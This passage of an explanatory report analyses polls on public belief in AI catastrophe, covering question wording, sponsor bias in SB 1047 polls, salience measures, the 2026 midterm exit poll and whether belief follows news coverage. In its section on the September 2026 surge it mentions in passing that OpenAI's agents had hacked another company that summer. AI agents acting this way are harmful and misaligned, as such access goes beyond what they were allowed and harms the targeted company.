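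Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Most of the public is presumably closer to the newcomers, so the result suggests that an hour of argument could shift many people's answers. The newcomers weren't answering at random, since random answers would have moved down about as often as up.

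The study can't show how much the talk persuaded the attendees. It had no comparison group that took the survey twice without hearing the talk, and some attendees may have felt they ought to report more worry after listening to Soares, who also co-wrote the paper. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and half of those present are missing from the matched sample. Nobody surveyed the attendees again a month later, which would have been the best test of whether the new estimates were firm.

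### Agreeing, fifty-fifty and careless clicking

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. In an experiment by Schuman and Presser, a majority of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and a majority of a second, similar group agreed with the reverse. The remedy is to have people choose between two statements, or to give half the sample the opposite statement.

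A June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation, used both formats. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 84% agreed that there was "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure that someone addressed it. Respondents who accepted only one of these two claims had no way to say so. In the same agree-or-disagree format, 82% agreed with a statement on proving control before building AI smarter than humans, and 86% agreed with one on a guaranteed off switch.

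When the same voters had to choose between two policies, their support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI depended heavily on the alternative. 63% chose the ban over no regulation at all, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety measures. Both figures are valid, but a headline that gave only the 63% would mislead anyone who took it as the share whose preferred policy was a ban.

Questions that ask for a percentage have a different weakness. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that some respondents say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea. In an invented example, a fifth of a sample does this and everyone else gives real estimates that average 20%. The mean is then 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 26%, which happens to match the mean Rethink Priorities reported in 2023. If a pollster publishes the full distribution, readers can check for a cluster of answers at 50%.

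Before the talk, the median answer in the Harvard survey was in a band described as "roughly a coin flip", and only 17% of respondents were very or completely confident in their estimates. Some of the respondents who chose that band probably meant that they didn't know.

Careless respondents are a particular problem in opt-in online panels, where some people click through surveys to collect the reward. Pew Research Center estimated in 2020 that bogus respondents made up 4% to 7% of such samples. Suppose that 5% of the public truly hold a belief, and that 6% of the sample answer at random between yes and no. The poll will show

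0.94 × 5 + 0.06 × 50 = 7.7%.

In that case, more than a third of the apparent believers are respondents who clicked carelessly. Pew also found that these bogus respondents favour positive answers. If all of them said yes, measured belief would be 0.94 × 5 + 6 = 10.7%, more than twice the true 5%.

Random answers distort large percentages much less. With the same 6% answering at random, a true 64% would appear as about 63%. Careless answers therefore cannot explain the majorities in the Politico and Quinnipiac polls. They could have inflated the one figure on near-term catastrophe, the 9% from Rethink's April 2023 poll. If 6% of that sample had answered at random, and half of those answers had counted toward the 9%, the true share would have been about 6.4%.

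Pollsters can include questions to identify people who aren't reading, and AIPI weighted its June 2026 sample partly by who passed them. Random recruitment also helps but is uncommon in this field. Of 112 AI studies that Dreksler and colleagues classified by sampling method, 18% used probability samples and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

### Competing polls on one California bill

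In 2024, supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047 both paid for polls. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. While the bill was still in the legislature, The American Prospect reported who was behind several of the polls.

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, said in its press release *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) that it had paid for YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted the results of Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). AIPI ran its own series of polls, including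 *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Its director wrote the questions for a September poll, AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation.

| Poll, 2024 | Who was behind it | Sample | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 18–22 May | Co-sponsor of the bill | 800 likely California voters | Companies must test the most powerful AI and add "reasonable safeguards" if it could cause catastrophe, such as by creating biological weapons. No opposing argument | 77% | Not given |
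| AIPI, 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency, possible fines of "tens of millions of dollars" for small startups, and a warning that companies might leave. No supporting argument | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov, 11–13 September | Co-sponsor of the bill | 1,136 US registered voters | Nearly the same description as in May, with a note that the bill could have national effects | 78% | 12% |
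| AIPI and Ball, 13–14 September | AIPI and a sceptic of regulation | 1,018 likely California voters | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

Support among Californians ranged from 28% to 77% in polls taken within three months. AIPI's polls put support at 59% in July and 65% in early August, days before the Chamber's poll found 28%. Opinion may have moved a little over the summer, but most of the difference must come from what respondents read in each poll.

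The Chamber told The American Prospect that its question came directly from language in the bill. But the bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on training a model, which few small startups could afford. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained that the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". Earlier in the same poll, the Chamber had also told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

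The co-sponsors' polls were also slanted, though less crudely. It is hard to object to "reasonable safeguards" against biological weapons when no cost is mentioned. After its main question, YouGov asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, this time without a "not sure" option, and 80% said sign while 20% said reject. Economic Security Project Action put the 80% in its headline. But the margin in favour had fallen from 66 points to 60, so more of the undecided seem to have opposed the bill than supported it.

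The two polls in the table that gave arguments from both sides found 59% and 62% in favour. The joint poll is the most credible of the five, because each author had a reason to veto wording that helped the other. It suggests that a majority of Californians leaned towards the bill after hearing a short case for and against it. But most can't have had a settled view of SB 1047 itself. When AIPI asked in July how state legislators should vote, 38% were unsure, even after reading the arguments.

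Voters could still have applied firm principles to each description. Someone who always wants protection from biological weapons and never wants to bankrupt startups would support the bill under one description and oppose it under the other. Likewise, a person's answer about AI destroying humanity may reflect a stable wish for caution, even if she has no stable estimate of the danger.

### What averages can still reveal

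A poll can be informative even when individual answers are unstable. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined decades of American polls and argued that the public as a whole holds stable opinions, which change for understandable reasons when events and information change. They reasoned that individual errors largely cancel out in a big sample.

Suppose a poll asks 1,000 people whether AI could end humanity, and 300 have a firm view while 700 answer by tossing a coin. If 80% of the firm group say yes, the total is 240 of them plus about 350 coin-tossers, or 59% of the sample. Chance among the coin-tossers would usually shift the total by less than three points, so a second poll would also give roughly 59%. If belief in the firm group then fell to 60%, the total would drop to 53%. The poll would detect a real change of opinion, but a 20-point fall in the firm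 group would appear as a six-point fall overall.

The level of 59% is far less informative than the change. Only 24% of the sample firmly believe that AI could end humanity, and most of the apparent majority is noise. If everyone in the sample answered by tossing a coin, the result would be about 50% every year, and public opinion would look steady. Converse found something similar in his interviews, where the totals barely moved while many individuals switched sides. The steady 62% in the Reuters/Ipsos polls of voters therefore does not prove that the same people hold the same belief from year to year.

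Errors in people's answers cancel out only when they point in different directions. A tendency to agree, or a one-sided description, biases everyone's answers the same way, and a larger sample doesn't fix that. Comparing two rounds of the same question removes the bias if it is constant, but not if frightening news before one round brought the same alarming thoughts to everyone's mind. A forecaster can therefore learn more from a change between identical polls than from any single percentage, if she also knows what respondents had been hearing.

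### Five tests for a published poll

1. Look for a "don't know" option and see how many people took it. If there was none, assume that some of the believers would have chosen it. If the question asked for a percentage, look for a cluster of answers at 50%.
2. Reverse the claim. A figure from an agree-or-disagree statement needs support from a question in which people chose between two positions, each with its best argument.
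3. Find out who paid, then read the full questionnaire, including the questions that came first. If the sponsor has published only a summary, wait for the rest.
4. Check how the pollster recruited people and screened out careless ones. In an opt-in poll without attention checks, a result below about 10% could be largely noise.
5. Look for a second interview with the same people, weeks or months later. If there is none, an identical question to a fresh sample can show whether the total has moved, but not whether anyone's belief is firm.

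## What the belief leads voters to want, and how much it matters

In 2026 polls, half or more of Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but fewer than one in ten put AI among the issues that mattered most to them. Public support for a slowdown gives politicians a reason to worry about doing nothing, but the low priority voters give AI makes it easier to wait. How much pressure belief in catastrophe puts on a government therefore depends on both what the believers want and how much they care about getting it.

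### Pausing, slowing and regulating

In its September 2026 poll for Politico, Public First asked people in six countries whether AI is already good enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because of the large benefits it could bring. Depending on the country, 45% to 51% chose the pause and 31% to 40% chose to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report. Support for a pause was highest in Britain, at only 51%, although Digi24 wrote that majorities in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted one.

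Some people who see a risk of catastrophe don't want a pause. Sixty percent of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk, but 44% chose the pause and 40% chose to continue. At least 16% of Trump's voters therefore saw the risk and did not choose the pause, which is more than a quarter of those who saw it. The share could be higher, because some voters may have chosen the pause without seeing the risk. Nearly half of Trump's voters also said that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

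Slowing AI down attracts less opposition than pausing it. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans said a slowdown would be good and 13% said it would be bad, The Straits Times reported. The remaining third were unsure or did not answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

In January 2026, 57% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*. Half of voters said the same in a September poll described in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). In an October AP-NORC poll, the figure was 64%, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The January and October polls don't show that concern about the pace of AI grew over those nine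 months. The October figure is higher, but 15% of Blue Rose's respondents were unsure, compared with almost none of AP-NORC's. Among the Blue Rose respondents who gave a definite answer, 57/85, or 67%, said AI was moving too fast.

When pollsters set safety against international competition, large majorities choose safety. The split was 73% to 23% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Neither question included the possible downsides of caution.

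A forced choice also doesn't show how many people want both. AP-NORC had respondents rate each goal separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China, so at least a quarter must have said both. These people would support a safety law until an opponent persuaded them that it would help China.

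A lasting pause would probably need other countries to join, and Americans disagree about whether to work with them. Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters in May 2026 wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans opposed it.

Regulation that lets development continue is the most popular policy. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and 66% chose them over a ban on more powerful systems. A survey in nine European countries similarly found that people wanted rules but not bans, according to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*.

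The most careful study of these preferences is an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint design, in which respondents compare pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, relied on either government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one changed people's choices.

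Proposals that aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that aimed at innovation. The other two features had about a quarter of that effect. Since respondents picked one proposal from each pair, the 12-point gap means that they chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This gap is narrower than Reuters/Ipsos's 73% to 23% partly because in many pairs both proposals had the same aim. If half the pairs did, respondents chose the safety proposal in about 62% of the pairs in which the aims differed.

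The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States and was not statistically significant in China. It did not vary with left-right ideology. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety than other respondents. If politicians listen more to such people, a poll of the whole public will overstate the demand for safety that politicians hear.

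### Fear of catastrophe and fear of job loss

People who fear extinction and people who fear unemployment may want different laws. Limits on the most powerful models might reassure the first group, while help for workers might be enough for the second. None of these polls has a public table comparing what the two groups want. The Argument's June 2026 poll covered both dangers, but only the magazine's paying subscribers can see the full cross-tabulations.

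Lundgren and Tallberg come closest to an answer. Respondents who saw AI as riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. But people can call AI risky because they fear for their jobs, their privacy or humanity's survival. The experiment's proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, not extinction.

The two groups probably overlap a lot. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting the country's workforce was about as popular a goal as keeping AI under human control. If eight in ten people rated each goal as extremely or very important, at least six in ten gave that rating to both.

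People who never think about extinction can also support a slowdown. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was job losses, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. That worry gives him good reason to want AI to slow down, whether or not he believes it could cause extinction.

Some popular remedies for job loss would do nothing about catastrophe. In a March 2026 Blue Rose poll of 6,594 Americans, 58% said the government's priority as AI grows should be jobs and basic benefits for workers displaced by AI, even if that limited technology companies' profits, while 20% chose incentives for those companies to outcompete the rest of the world. To protect people from job losses, 54% wanted the government to create good jobs and 17% wanted direct payments. Jain reported that voters in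 The Argument's poll opposed banning automation in most industries; the exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing.

Congress could therefore respond to much of the public's anxiety about AI with a jobs program, without regulating frontier models. A forecaster who assumes that every worried voter supports frontier safety laws will overestimate how many such laws will pass.

### How pollsters measure salience

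Pollsters measure salience in three main ways. They can ask people to say in their own words what the most important problem facing the country is, to choose it from a list, or to rate the importance of each issue separately.

In *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued that survey questions about the "most important problem" mix up how important people consider an issue with how much of a problem it is at the time. Voters in a prosperous country may care a great deal about the economy but not call it a problem.

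As a rough illustration, suppose a voter rates each issue out of ten for importance and for how badly it is going, then multiplies the two ratings. She gives the economy 9 and 2, for a score of 18, and AI 5 and 4, for a score of 20. She will name AI as the biggest problem, although the economy matters almost twice as much to her. If a recession raises the economy's second rating to 8, its score becomes 72 and she will name the economy instead, even though her view of AI has not changed.

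Having voters pick from a list of issues does not solve this. *Opposition to data centers growing* (Emerson College Polling, 2026) reports that the share of voters nationally who picked the economy as their top issue fell from 38% in June 2026 to 27% in July, while the share who picked threats to democracy rose from 18% to 28%. Voters' concern about their money surely did not fall that much in four weeks.

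Wlezien's criticism suggests that these questions underestimate concern about future dangers. In July 2026, a survey of 1,004 likely voters for the news outlet Puck asked for the biggest issue "facing the country today". Only 2% chose AI first and another 2% chose it second (*July 2026 Omnibus Topline*, 2026). But a voter who expected AI to cause a catastrophe in 2040 could honestly have answered with the cost of living, because the question was about today.

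Rankings also don't show the distance between issues. In January 2026 Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance, but found that it had risen more than any other over the previous year. An issue that starts near the bottom can climb quickly and still matter little to most voters.

AI looks far more important when people rate each issue separately. Chapman University's annual survey measures how much Americans fear each of many possible dangers. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reported that AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy came seventh. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year. Extinction was not among the AI fears that Marketplace listed.

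### Believers who rank AI low

The Argument's poll is the only one here that shows how belief in extinction relates to how highly voters rank AI as an issue. Jain reported that 27% of voters thought extinction likely, 6% put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| Share of all voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
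|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not say it is likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two issues (2/27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4/73). Rounding in the published figures could account for the whole difference. Believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to have made people hardly any more likely to treat it as a leading political issue.

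The table also suggests that two-thirds of the voters who cared most about AI did not think extinction likely. A candidate who wants to win over voters focused on AI would do better to find out what else worries them. The 2% in the top left cell is only about 60 people, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

Some people who expect extinction may rank AI so low because they doubt that a government can prevent it, and others may have answered without holding a real opinion. Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compared AI with abortion. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 gave little indication of how much the decision would hurt Republicans that year.

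If Jain is right, low salience in June 2026 is a poor guide to salience after a disaster. But a forecaster would then need to predict the disaster, and a poll of catastrophe belief doesn't help do that.

### The November exit poll

The exit poll seems to be the best evidence that AI mattered to voters in the November 2026 midterms. More than half of voters said AI data centers were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). NBC's similar figure is not separate confirmation, because one company, SSRS, ran the exit poll for a group of outlets that included the major television networks and the Associated Press (The Standard, *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*).

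SSRS combines interviews at polling places with thousands of interviews before election day (Edwards-Levy, 2025, *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*). Its earliest figures can change because analysts later adjust them to match the election results.

Voters rated each issue separately, so they could call any number of issues a major factor. CBS News (2026) reported that roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. The next table shows these figures alongside those from Puck's July survey, in which voters had to choose among issues.

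| Issue | Biggest issue, Puck | First or second biggest, Puck | Major or crucial factor, exit poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 29% | 45% | Nearly 90% |
| Corruption | 17% | 30% | About 90% |
| AI (data centers in the exit poll) | 2% | 4% | Over 50% |

The exit poll's figure for the cost of living is twice that in Puck's top-two question, its figure for corruption is three times as high, and its figure for AI is more than twelve times as high. Some of the difference for AI may come from the months between the polls, and some from the mention of data centers, but most of it probably comes from the question format. An issue can gain in a list question only if another loses, but when voters rate issues separately, every issue can score highly, and those that few people would put first have the most room to rise.

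The three exit-poll figures add up to about 230%, so the average voter called more than two of the three issues a major factor. If 90% named corruption and 90% named the cost of living, at least 80% named both. About 50% named AI data centers, so at least 30% of all voters named all three issues. At least three in five of the voters who named AI data centers therefore had two other major reasons for their vote.

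Suppose a voter has decided to vote against her congressman because of grocery prices. When an interviewer asks about corruption, she says it was a major factor in her decision, because she thinks he is corrupt. When asked about AI data centers, she says they were a major factor too, because she dislikes the one near her house. She would still vote against him if he had opposed the data center.

A stricter measure is the share of voters who call an issue "crucial". Head Topics' *AP Voter Poll Links Trump Policies and Inflation to Republican Midterm Losses* (2026) reports that more than half of voters said this about corruption. CBS News said only that data centers were "not the most crucial issue".

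Besides noise and electricity bills, local opponents of data centers complain about lower property values and heavy water use, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. None of these complaints is about extinction. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* called data centers "a convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future, and linked the backlash to inequality and the power of technology billionaires. Earlier in the year, CBS News found that people who did not want a data center nearby worried about the environment and resources.

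CBS News found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed a data center in their community. But the harm they had in mind could have been anything from lost jobs to human extinction. SSRS would have had to ask about AI safety and data centers in separate questions to tell these motives apart.

Party loyalty also limited the issue's effect on votes. Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, and CBS News argued from this that the opposition had helped the party. But Democrats won the election, so most members of almost any large group of voters probably backed them. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. An issue can change votes only if voters think one party would handle it better, and Ortutay and Sanders reported that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI.

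Experiments can show more directly whether an issue changes votes. Blue Rose showed survey respondents more than a thousand political videos between January 2025 and March 2026 and measured how much each one increased support for Democrats. Videos that attacked corporations over AI in populist terms raised support more than videos on other topics. Respondents gave their answers in the same survey, so the effect may fade before election day. The example script Blue Rose published promises people who lose their jobs to AI a new job, health care and protection from losing their homes, and does not mention extinction.

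## Testing whether belief follows news coverage

If people fear AI catastrophe only when the news covers it heavily, a forecaster can count headlines instead of using polls. Researchers have compared news coverage with public concern since 1968. Their methods would work for AI too, but the polling data is lacking because no pollster seems to have asked the same question about AI catastrophe every month.

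### How coverage affects concern

In the autumn of 1968, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they thought were the key issues of the presidential campaign, and measured how much attention nine news outlets serving the area gave to each issue. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), the study that gave agenda-setting its name, reported a correlation of 0.97 between the voters' emphasis and that of the news, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the study compared only five issues at one moment, so it couldn't show whether news coverage shaped voters' concerns or editors were covering what voters already cared about.

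In *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973), Ray Funkhouser also compared news coverage with real conditions. He counted articles on 14 issues in three American news magazines and used Gallup's polls on the most important problem facing the country to measure public concern. The rankings of the issues by coverage and by public concern had a correlation of 0.78. Coverage matched statistics on the problems themselves less closely. Coverage of the Vietnam War, campus unrest and urban riots peaked a year or two before the events did, and public concern followed the coverage more than the conditions. If AI is similar, public worry will depend more on the number of articles about dangerous systems than on how dangerous the systems are.

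Coverage probably affects belief most when people have no direct experience of an issue. In 1978 Harold Zucker compared television news with Gallup polls and found that coverage came before public concern about pollution, drug abuse and the energy crisis. He found no such pattern for the cost of living, unemployment or crime, which people notice without watching the news. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so it should be an extreme case of the first kind of issue.

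Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder used experiments to determine whether news coverage shapes public concern or follows it. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch secretly edited recordings of the evening news for several days. One group saw a story each day about weaknesses in America's defenses, and another group saw none. Among those who saw the stories, defense rose from sixth to second in a ranking of eight national problems. In a later round, stories about pollution also raised concern, but stories about inflation did not, probably because viewers already considered inflation so important.

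All these studies measured how important people thought an issue was, not how likely they thought a disaster was. A surge of coverage could therefore raise AI's low ranking among voters' concerns without increasing belief in catastrophe. That change would not show up in a poll about extinction.

Public attention also fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, expects a quick solution, learns how much it would have to give up to solve it, and then loses interest. He thought the cycle was most likely for problems that most people don't suffer from directly. He also argued that agencies and laws created during the alarm often outlast it. A short burst of concern could therefore affect policy, but only if a government acted before the concern passed.

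### What drove concern about climate change

The causes of news coverage may predict concern better than the coverage itself. In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 American surveys into a quarterly index of concern from 2002 to 2010 and tested whether the index changed with extreme weather, scientific information, news coverage, campaigning and cues from political elites, such as statements and votes in Congress.

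News coverage had an important effect on national concern, but the amount of coverage depended largely on politicians' actions and the economy. Cues from political elites had some of the largest effects. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress made statements in favor of action and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills. Extreme weather had no detectable effect.

The same could happen with AI. If senators' speeches produce both the coverage and the concern, a forecaster could learn most of what a poll shows by listening to the senators. The climate study also shows how to work around the shortage of identical polls. The researchers built their index from many differently worded questions, using only changes in the answers to each one. This method requires pollsters to ask each question at least twice, which few have done for AI catastrophe.

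### Testing which moves first

For AI, a researcher would start by counting the articles each month, in a fixed set of outlets, that mention AI together with terms such as "extinction" or "wipe out humanity". She would divide each outlet's count by its total number of articles, so that a larger output would not be mistaken for greater alarm, and read a sample of the articles to remove film reviews. To measure belief, she would use one poll question with identical wording every month.

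She could then run a lagged regression, which predicts this month's belief from last month's figures:

B(t) = a + b × B(t−1) + c × M(t−1) + error.

B is the percentage who believe in catastrophe, M is the number of articles, and t is the month. The term with b accounts for belief persisting from month to month, so c measures what last month's coverage adds. If coverage improves the prediction by more than chance would, economists say coverage "Granger-causes" belief, after Clive Granger, who devised the test. The phrase is misleading because the test shows whether coverage helps predict belief, not whether it causes it.

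Suppose the estimates are a = 4, b = 0.9 and c = 0.02. With no coverage, belief settles at 40%, since 4 + 0.9 × 40 = 40. One month with 100 articles raises it to 42% the next month. If the coverage then stops, the extra two points shrink by a tenth each month, so about half remains after seven months. A poll taken in that period would partly reflect earlier coverage.

The researcher must also test whether last month's belief predicts this month's coverage, because editors who see that readers click on stories about extinction will commission more of them. If belief and coverage each help to predict the other, the researcher cannot conclude that one simply follows the other.

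When a scare builds up and reaches the public within a week, coverage and belief rise in the same month, so monthly figures can't show which rose first. Coverage may also rise first without affecting belief, for example when newspapers preview a summit that would have alarmed people anyway.

### Holding coverage constant

Adding policy to the comparison requires another calculation. Suppose that over many months belief has a correlation of 0.5 with some measure of policy, such as the number of AI safety bills. A campaigner might call that good evidence that belief predicts policy. But suppose also that belief has a correlation of 0.8 with media coverage, and that coverage has one of 0.6 with policy. The partial correlation removes whatever coverage can predict from both belief and policy, then compares what remains:

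(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.6²)) = 0.02 / 0.48 ≈ 0.04.

On its own, belief accounted for 25% of the variation in policy (0.5 squared). Once news coverage was included in the forecast, belief accounted for less than 0.2% of the remaining variation.

The researcher could not conclude from a partial correlation near zero that belief has no influence. If coverage drives both belief and policy, the expected correlation between belief and policy is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. It is also 0.48 if public belief drives coverage and coverage then drives policy. Controlling for coverage brings the partial correlation close to zero in both cases, but in the second case it does so by removing the influence the researcher was looking for.

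The opposite error is possible when the same events drive coverage, belief and policy. Suppose the severity of AI accidents has a correlation of 0.7 with each of the three, and they have no effect on one another. Each pair will then have a correlation of 0.49. Holding coverage constant leaves a correlation of about 0.33 between belief and policy, which could be mistaken for an effect of belief on policy. Belief improves the forecast here only because coverage is an imperfect measure of how bad the accidents were, so a forecaster who could measure their severity directly would gain nothing from the poll.

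Short records make these tests harder. With 24 months of data, an estimate of 0.04 is compatible with values from about −0.4 to 0.4, and the true range is wider because each month's figures resemble those of the month before. Narrowing the range to 0.1 on either side of the estimate would take more than 30 years of monthly polls.

### The surge of September 2026

September 2026 offers a rough test, because attention to extinction grew within days. The blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) gives a chronology. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Evan Hubinger backed him the next day with his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that the industry should deliberately slow the growth of AI's capabilities, and the heads of rival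 companies endorsed it.

Most of what the public was hearing was already familiar to people in the field. Axios pointed out that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, that Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%, and that Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% the year before. Attention therefore changed far more than expert estimates did. This makes the episode a better test of whether belief follows coverage than an accident would be, although the resignation was itself an event and OpenAI's agents had hacked another company that summer.

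The rise in the Reuters/Ipsos series was small. In the poll that closed on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, The Straits Times reported. The September figure was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. But each poll has a margin of error of about three points, which makes the margin on the change about four points, so the true change could have been anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven.

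Even a rise of seven points would be modest. Since 69% of Americans had followed the news about calls for a slowdown, it would mean a net shift among only about one in ten of them. Half of the sample still gave no view on whether AI's impact was positive or negative. The question is also about society in general, so it could miss a growing fear of extinction among people who already thought AI harmful.

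Some commentators saw a larger effect. SmarterArticles wrote that belief "rose on cue", comparing 53% in YouGov's October 2025 poll with 63% in Politico's September poll. But the two polls worded the question differently, which may account for the whole gap.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed Americans twice before the warnings. In February and March 2026, 41.9% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years. In June and July, 39.5% did, a change well within sampling error. The center interviewed 1,241 people both times, and their individual answers showed no significant shift either. So there was no clear upward trend that would have produced a higher reading in September without the warnings.

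Opposition to new data centers near respondents' homes did rise between the waves, from 49% to 61%, although the share who said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78% to 76%. Coverage of data centers may have grown, or people may have started to notice the buildings and the bills. Either way, a count of all AI news would have been a poor predictor of this change, so researchers should count coverage of the specific danger the poll asks about.

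Reports from after the surge describe growing concern in the United States and Britain. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) drew on interviews from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings. Both concern AI's risks in general. For catastrophe, the most useful comparison is still the Reuters/Ipsos figure for voters, which was about 62% in both August 2025 and early October 2026. If the coverage raised that figure, the increase was small or disappeared within weeks, unless belief had first fallen between the two polls.

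### Trends within one survey series

Such dips do happen. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. Its first and latest readings in the table almost match, but those in between differ.

| Interview dates | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
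| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | Not given | Not given | 36% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The November 2023 figures come from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and MarketingProfs, a trade publisher, reported the 36% figure a year later. Concern fell by ten points in 20 months, then rose by nine points in the next 16 months. Both changes are too large to be sampling error. Comparing only 2023 with 2026 would miss them and make belief look too stable to predict anything.

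Parts of this pattern fit the media explanation. YouGov polled in April 2023, just after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which was front-page news. Belief was lowest a few weeks after the 2024 presidential election, when other subjects filled the news. But belief had fully recovered by spring 2026, five months before Coxon resigned, so the surge in coverage in September 2026 can't have caused the recovery. Coverage of Nate Soares's book, published in September 2025, and of a public statement that October calling for a ban on superintelligence might have. Without a monthly count of articles, this explanation is only plausible.

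The November 2023 reading fits the media explanation less well. OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, three days earlier, and the company dominated the news. Yet concern about extinction was slightly lower than in April, perhaps because people saw the affair as a boardroom quarrel. In Britain that month, the government hosted an international AI Safety Summit, and newspapers carried many warnings about humanity's future. According to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, only 18% of Britons said they first thought of humanity's survival when they thought about AI, while 50% first thought of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs. These figures had barely changed since an earlier round. That is surprising, because a question about first thoughts comes close to measuring what agenda-setting should affect.

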